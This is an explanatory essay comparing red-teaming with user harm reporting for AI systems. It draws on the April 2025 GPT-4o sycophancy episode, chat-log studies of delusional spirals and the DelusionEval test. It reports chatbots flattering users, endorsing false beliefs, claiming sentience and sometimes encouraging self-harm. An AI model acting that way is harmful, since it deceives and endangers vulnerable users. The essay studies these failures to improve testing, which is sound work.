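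Reports of drug side effects raise a similar problem. Databases contain more reports about women than about men, and researchers have often looked for biological causes. In *A gender hypothesis of sex disparities in adverse drug events*, cited by Dai and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose that social factors, including how often people see a doctor, could explain much of the gap. If women made up half of a drug's users but accounted for 60% of the reports, they would only have to report side effects 1.2 times as readily as the average user for that to explain the whole gap.

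According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), sudden and dramatic harm to an outspoken, well-resourced, English-speaking person tends to be more likely to reach public incident databases than slow or diffuse harm to marginalised or remote people. In the paper's hypothetical example, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. Nobody can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern. Comparing reports across groups could help here, because applicants could report a refusal without knowing that their postcode caused it, though they would still need somewhere to report it.

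Social media also draws more attention to some problems than others. Complaints about ChatGPT's April 2025 update spread quickly on Twitter, where users could post funny or alarming screenshots and others could agree. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" in long conversations with ChatGPT, and in many cases the delusions had started before the update. Dai and colleagues noted in June 2025 that OpenAI had withdrawn the update but published nothing that specifically addressed the delusions. They suspect that long personal stories were easier to treat as isolated cases, though they acknowledge that the delusions were harder to fix.

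The simplest way for the hospital to deal with unequal reporting is to assume a generous limit for b and act only on groups that exceed it, but this does nothing for groups that stay silent. Some statistical methods treat people who haven't reported as unknown cases rather than as unharmed, and estimate how many were affected, but they need their own assumptions about who reports.

Collecting other evidence is more reliable. The hospital could ring a random sample of patients from each group and ask whether they found a mistake and whether they reported it. It could also have staff compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the appointments, if patients agree, which would reveal mistakes that patients hadn't noticed. But random checks usually miss rare mistakes, so the hospital still needs reports to find them.

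### False and organised reports

A campaign can distort the results more easily than the guarantees suggest. Suppose the hospital has 160 genuine reports, 32 of them (20%) from interpreter patients, so the group is not over-represented. If someone submits 40 invented reports in these patients' names, the group's share rises to 72 of 200, or 36%, and the group appears over-represented by a factor of 1.8. A campaign could also hide a harmed group by submitting reports in the names of patients outside it.

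The tests protect against false alarms caused by chance, but not against those caused by deliberately false reports. In their basic form, they also assume that one report doesn't influence the next. Honest people can break that assumption too, for instance if a news story prompts hundreds of them to report in the same week.

Dai and colleagues warn that people may manipulate the reports. They cite review bombing, in which crowds give a product bad reviews as a protest, and experiments in which some participants deliberately worked against the system. They suggest checking a sample of the reports. If staff choose 50 at random from each group and can confirm 40 from most groups but only 20 from one, they should discount that group's total or look for an organised campaign. Staff should choose the sample before they see the result, so that they don't check only the groups they doubt. Requiring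 an appointment number would stop most outsiders from filing reports, but a public chatbot with free accounts has no equally simple defence.

### Settling complaints and looking for patterns

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints one at a time. A reply from the bank is useful to someone with a wrong charge even if nobody else has the same problem. By contrast, the officials who run VAERS, the US vaccine safety reporting system, look for patterns across reports. When they find one, they investigate further and may publish a warning.

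The myocarditis case shows why the second approach needs more than a total number of reports. Doctors first noticed that the condition seemed common after vaccination. Researchers later broke the reports down by age and sex and found that the extra risk was mainly to young men. Vaccine monitoring usually compares reports of a symptom with its past frequency, which helps to decide which symptom to investigate. The comparison by Dai and colleagues helps show who is affected. An AI developer would need both comparisons, because it doesn't know in advance what the harm will be or whom it will affect.

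The developer would also have to sort free-text complaints into kinds of harm before counting them. Language models can help with this. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups Claude conversations by topic and has Claude label the groups. But Clio analyses conversations in general, so it shows what people use Claude for, not which conversations they thought went wrong. Dai and colleagues consider less formal methods like this acceptable for some purposes, but a statistical guarantee more useful for persuading a company or a court. Discrimination cases often begin with one person's experience and become class actions, where evidence about the whole group matters.

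However, evidence of a pattern doesn't settle individual cases. If patients who use interpreters experience mistakes 1.4 times as often as the average patient, about 29% of their mistakes are beyond what the average rate would produce. The hospital can't tell which mistakes make up that 29%, and it has to correct all of them anyway.

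## Comparing what testers and users find

In 2024, alongside their matching experiment, Weidinger and colleagues made the most direct comparison between testers and users. They sampled conversations from three red-teaming exercises (STAR itself, the 2023 event at DEF CON and Anthropic's early work with crowdworkers) and others in which ordinary users had flagged something a chatbot did. Software sorted the conversations into 20 groups by subject, and reviewers labelled each group. The table shows some of the counts as shares of each set and combines a few related topics.

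| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11% | 3% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Hate and bias (three topics) | 6% | 15% | 7% | 51% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Passwords and personal data (two topics) | 3% | 3% | 25% | 0.4% |
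| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The first two topics make up 44% of what users flagged, but about 1% or less of each red-teaming set. Requests for help with malicious acts make up 21% of Anthropic's set and 0.4% of the flagged conversations. Some of those few flags could come from users annoyed that the chatbot refused, rather than from users reporting misuse.

The three exercises differ from each other about as much as they differ from the conversations users flagged. One way to measure how alike two sets of conversations are is to take the smaller of their two shares for each of the 20 topics and add these up, so that identical sets would score 100%. The flagged conversations score 45% with DEF CON, 31% with STAR and 30% with Anthropic, while the exercises score 34% to 41% with each other. DEF CON's conversations therefore resemble users' complaints more than either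 of the other exercises. Much of the gap between testers and users probably comes from the tasks the organisers set. STAR told many of its testers to provoke hate speech and stereotypes, and half of its conversations are about hate and bias.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The conversations involve different models and date from different years between 2022 and early 2024. A flag means only that a user disliked something, so a flagged response, such as a bad restaurant tip, may have harmed nobody. The red-teaming sets include failed attacks, while the users' set contains only complaints. STAR's testers couldn't upload documents, so they couldn't test some ordinary uses. Advice may also attract many flags because people ask for it often, and we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many of those conversations went well.

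Later work supports the general picture, but with judgments about the field rather than a new count. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* observes that most AI safety research assumes somebody is attacking the system, and so overlooks many ways it can fail by accident. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused a public controversy. Following individual problems from release to repair gives a better idea of what testers and users each contributed.

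### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

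The results before release were mostly good. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI normally red-teams its most advanced models and risky new products, but its account doesn't mention any red-teaming of this update.

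OpenAI's own expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a less flattering account. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, some staff had doubts and the company released the update because users' response to it looked good.

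The episode is therefore poor evidence that testers can't find sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI could have done the same. But the episode does show that a serious problem may barely change an average. Suppose 100,000 people try an update and rate it once each. If it harms 100 of them and they all give it a thumbs-down, the approval rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A little extra flattery for everyone else could easily raise it by more than that.

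Users exposed the problem within a weekend of the update reaching everyone. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Dai and colleagues found that others posted conversations in which it endorsed the belief that the Earth is flat, and that some complained it had got worse at quantitative tasks. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, slightly less than the week that Dai and colleagues estimate. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even five days exposed a great many of them to the problem.

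OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the numbers look good. This is probably the most useful promise, because testers' warnings can't stop a release if the company acts only on statistics.

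### Delusions among users

Withdrawing the update solved only part of the problem, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Users had noticed a sudden change for the worse, but they were less likely to notice a fault that the previous version already had, and the people it affected most were often enjoying their conversations.

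Some of those people had written to the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the senders were enthusiastic, and probably would not have filled in a form asking what had gone wrong. Feedback buttons can miss such cases too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations that could leave people less able to judge or decide for themselves received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

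OpenAI also wasn't yet searching its users' conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Meanwhile, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how severe the harm could be, but journalists find people through lawsuits, relatives and tips, so the number is weak evidence of how common it was.

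Testers had given some early hints. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbingly detailed guidance. In 2024, outside red-teamers trying ChatGPT's new voice mode began thanking it more often, and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The launch of voice mode led OpenAI to study its users' emotional well-being for the first time. With researchers at MIT, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

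OpenAI's main fixes came much later than the rollback. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, and it improved the model's responses again in October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. This suggests how many people could be at risk if the chatbot responds badly, but not how many ChatGPT harmed, because many of them would have been ill anyway.

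More than 170 clinicians helped with this work by writing ideal answers, advising on what a good response looks like and comparing responses from different models. In difficult conversations about severe symptoms, they judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so recruiting experts doesn't settle every question about what a chatbot should say.

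### What users' conversations add

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detailed evidence, drawn from chats handed over by 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples to list 28 behaviours, then had a language model check every message for each one. The model agreed with the human majority on 78% of the 560 labels checked.

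The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, though this could be because people who were already absorbed were more likely to express it. In 69 messages, users disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%.

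A one-line complaint couldn't have revealed any of this. But the 19 people aren't representative of ChatGPT's users. Many came from a support group, only four gave their age or gender, and the researchers excluded logs that weren't in English. The researchers also had no logs from similar users who weren't harmed, so the study can't show which behaviours caused the delusions. They want companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases, which would help with both problems.

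Some of the same researchers then turned the logs into a test. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took from 18 users' logs stretches of up to 20 messages in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which another model checked for harmful behaviour. They then repeated this with the user's next message, again using the original conversation. Testers can therefore see how a new model would respond to a person in crisis without exposing such a person to it.

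About 86% of the chatbots' original replies showed behaviour linked to delusions. When the researchers reran the conversations with GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, the rate was 50%. The researchers had picked the conversations because the original replies were bad, so new replies would tend to look better even from exactly the same model. The rerun also lacked features of the real product, such as memory of earlier chats. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o had improved, and the 50% is a better baseline for newer models. GPT-5.4 did much better, at 16%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, at 64%. No model avoided every harmful behaviour, and newer or larger models weren't consistently better.

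GPT-5.4 facilitated self-harm or violence in fewer than 1% of tests, but it actively discouraged them in only 63%. It did worse in longer conversations. In one comparison, adding another 350 earlier messages before the test raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. A red-teamer who starts a new chat for every attack would miss this effect. The researchers released only the short version of the test data because they couldn't reliably remove personal details from hundreds of messages at a time, which makes the evidence needed to study harms that develop over long conversations harder to share.

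Regulators have asked for more testing and faster responses. In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked for safety tests, independent audits and recall procedures that have been shown to work (Fox Rothschild, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs*, 2025). They also wanted companies to let outside evaluators publish without their approval, and to publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs (Storyboard18, 2025). In 2026, people were still taking their experiences to journalists (CBS News, *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*) and to court. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treating his mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

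### A pattern that no single user could see

A person who has delusions after using a chatbot can describe what happened to them, but some problems become visible only when many users' reports are combined. Dai and colleagues recount one example, Mozilla's 2020–2021 browser-extension study of YouTube. It found that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst.

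Testers could have looked for this difference before release if somebody had suspected it. They would have needed people in many countries, and probably accounts with realistic viewing histories, because recommendations depend on what a person has watched. The volunteers already provided both. But they had chosen to install the extension, so the study may not have measured the gap accurately for other users. The finding still gave YouTube a good reason to investigate its recommendations in other languages.

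### The two methods point by point

| | Red-teaming | User reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reached | People the organiser recruits or who volunteer | Anyone affected who notices a problem and decides to report it |
| Harms it finds best | Misuse, and failures that appear within a few hours | Everyday errors, slow harms and local problems |
| Detail of the evidence | Full record of prompts, answers and model version | Anything from one sentence to months of conversations |
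| Delay | None, if the testers find the problem before release | Days to many months after release |
| Cost | Mostly paid for each exercise | Continues for as long as people use the system |
| Who bears the harm meanwhile | Testers, who agreed to take part and can stop | Users and other people, who mostly had no say |

User reporting can reach more groups than red-teaming, but neither reaches them automatically. STAR made an unusual effort to recruit a varied cohort, yet all its participants lived in the United States and only about 4% said they were 55 or older. An organiser who notices this gap can recruit more older people for the next exercise. If older people don't report problems, the developer can advertise the reporting channel to them or make it easier to use, but can't make them report.

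Red-teaming usually produces evidence that is easier to check than user reports, because the software records everything. But a complete record of an unrealistic conversation may be less informative than a partial record of a real one. Red-teamers pretending to be deluded would have to guess how a deluded person writes after three weeks of talking to a chatbot. The chat logs from 19 users show this, but they are available only because those users or their families were willing to give up a great deal of privacy.

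The delay in reporting depends on the kind of harm. It was a few days for the April update, but for delusions, about five months passed between the first emails and the release of GPT-5. OpenAI spent part of that time understanding the problem and training a better model, so a perfect reporting channel wouldn't have removed the whole delay. It could have helped OpenAI learn sooner that the emails and the Reddit posts described the same thing.

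Costs are harder to compare, because few organisations publish them. STAR took 3,236 hours of participants' time, or about 23 minutes per conversation, with roughly half spent on attacks and half on ratings. At $20 an hour, pay alone would be about $65,000. A channel that receives ten reports a day, each needing 20 minutes of staff time, would take about 1,200 hours a year. Reporting may therefore look cheaper at first, but the work continues every year, and the 1,200 hours don't include the time people spend reporting or account for the harm they suffered.

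The last row of the table matters most when the harm is serious. Red-teaming can distress testers, as it did the Korean participants, but organisers can screen, pay and warn them, and let them stop. Nobody asked ChatGPT's users whether they were willing to help discover that it encouraged delusions. A company can reasonably learn about a clumsy recommendation from users' complaints, but learning about suicides that way is much harder to justify when it could have tested for the risk.

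### Why reports can't replace tests for misuse

User reporting fails to catch misuse because the person who sees the harmful answer wanted it. Someone who persuades a chatbot to write a convincing scam email won't report the answer as harmful. The victim might complain to a bank or the police, but usually doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the email, let alone which one.

Security researchers do report ways to misuse a model, but this is testing, even though the results are submitted as reports. A developer can also monitor conversations for signs of misuse, as OpenAI's investigators did for fraud. Monitoring helps with models that run on the developer's own computers, but it does little for models people have downloaded, and it finds only what the developer thinks to look for.

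Reporting also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. If a chatbot misstates an appeal deadline and the city is willing to accept late appeals, the first people affected can still get a remedy, and early reports protect later users. But if a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, the first report could come after thousands of deaths. A developer should therefore test for any harm that it couldn't accept even once, however few reports mention it.

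### Why tests can't replace reports

Harms that develop slowly are difficult to test for because test sessions are short. A participant can't come to depend on a chatbot or gradually lose touch with their friends in 50 minutes. OpenAI's month-long study shows that longer trials are possible, but it followed people using a product that was already on sale, and some of the delusions took weeks to develop. Holding back every update for several months of trials would be expensive, and an update released in the meantime could change the result.

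Simulating users can partly solve this problem. *DelusionEval* notes that by August 2025 an independent researcher was testing chatbots with simulated users who showed signs of psychosis. Other researchers have since done similar work. A language model can play a user for hundreds of messages without getting tired or being hurt. These tests could now show, before a model is released, that it encourages delusions. However, the researchers knew what to simulate because real people had already described it.

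Local harms are also difficult to test for because there are too many places to cover. A chatbot that gives housing advice in 300 cities could be wrong about a different rule in each. A developer can't recruit testers who know all of these rules, and a council may change its rules the week after the test. A tenant who has just had a letter from the council knows that the chatbot is wrong about her case and can report it in a few minutes. Local users are also better placed than testers to notice errors about an expression used in one region, or a form that one office fills in differently from the others.

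Better models will probably reduce this disadvantage, since an automated tester can look up published rules for every city. But it still won't detect when a tenant misreads a technically correct answer.

### Using reports to plan the next exercise

OpenAI's response to the delusions is a rough example of how to connect the two methods. It consulted clinicians, defined the kinds of bad answer, built tests from difficult long conversations and made emotional reliance a standard part of its safety tests for future models. A developer could do this routinely instead of waiting for a crisis. For the city's housing-benefit chatbot, the procedure might look like this:

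1. Staff check the reports, deal with urgent ones and group those that describe the same problem.
2. For each group, they write down who was affected, what the person was trying to do, how long the conversation was and which version of the chatbot was in use.
3. They choose the next cohort from the groups that appear in the reports and from groups that have sent none.
4. Testers try to reproduce each problem, then vary the wording, language and length of the conversation to find out how far it extends.
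5. Engineers fix the problem, and the city repeats the tests before every later release.
6. Staff tell the people who reported the problem what the testers found and what has changed.

Suppose the city receives 60 reports in three months. Fifteen are about wrong appeal deadlines, and nine of those come from Somali speakers. Polish speakers make up 8% of users but haven't reported anything. For a cohort of 30, the city could invite six Somali speakers, six Polish speakers, four housing advisers and 14 other claimants. A random draw would include two or three Polish speakers on average, so inviting six gives the city a better chance of learning whether the chatbot works well in Polish or whether Polish speakers don't know where to report.

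The testers should start with the questions people actually asked. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline in one answer out of 20, they need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error. After the repair, they would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be fairly confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below 1%.

Testers will sometimes fail to reproduce a real problem. The tenant's chatbot may have remembered something from an earlier conversation, or the city may have updated it since. Staff should keep the report open and ask whether the tenant is willing to share more of the conversation. For sensitive cases, they can remove personal details and replay the conversation, as *DelusionEval* did, so the person doesn't have to go through it again. The testers who read it may still need support.

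Testers shouldn't work only from user reports, because they would miss the same problems those users miss and would hardly cover misuse. The city could give half the testing time to reported problems and divide the rest between free exploration and deliberate attacks, such as trying to get the chatbot to reveal another tenant's claim. It should also withhold some of the test questions from the engineers, who might otherwise correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

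Developers should also check testers' findings against users' experience. When red-teamers find a weakness, the developer often can't tell whether ordinary users run into it. Schwartz and colleagues suggest combining red-teaming with field tests to find out. The city could also search its earlier reports. If testers discover that the chatbot gives the wrong deadline to anyone who shares a tenancy, some old complaints that looked like misunderstandings may turn out to be correct. If the city has kept the conversations, it can look for other tenants who got the same wrong answer and contact them while there is still time to appeal.
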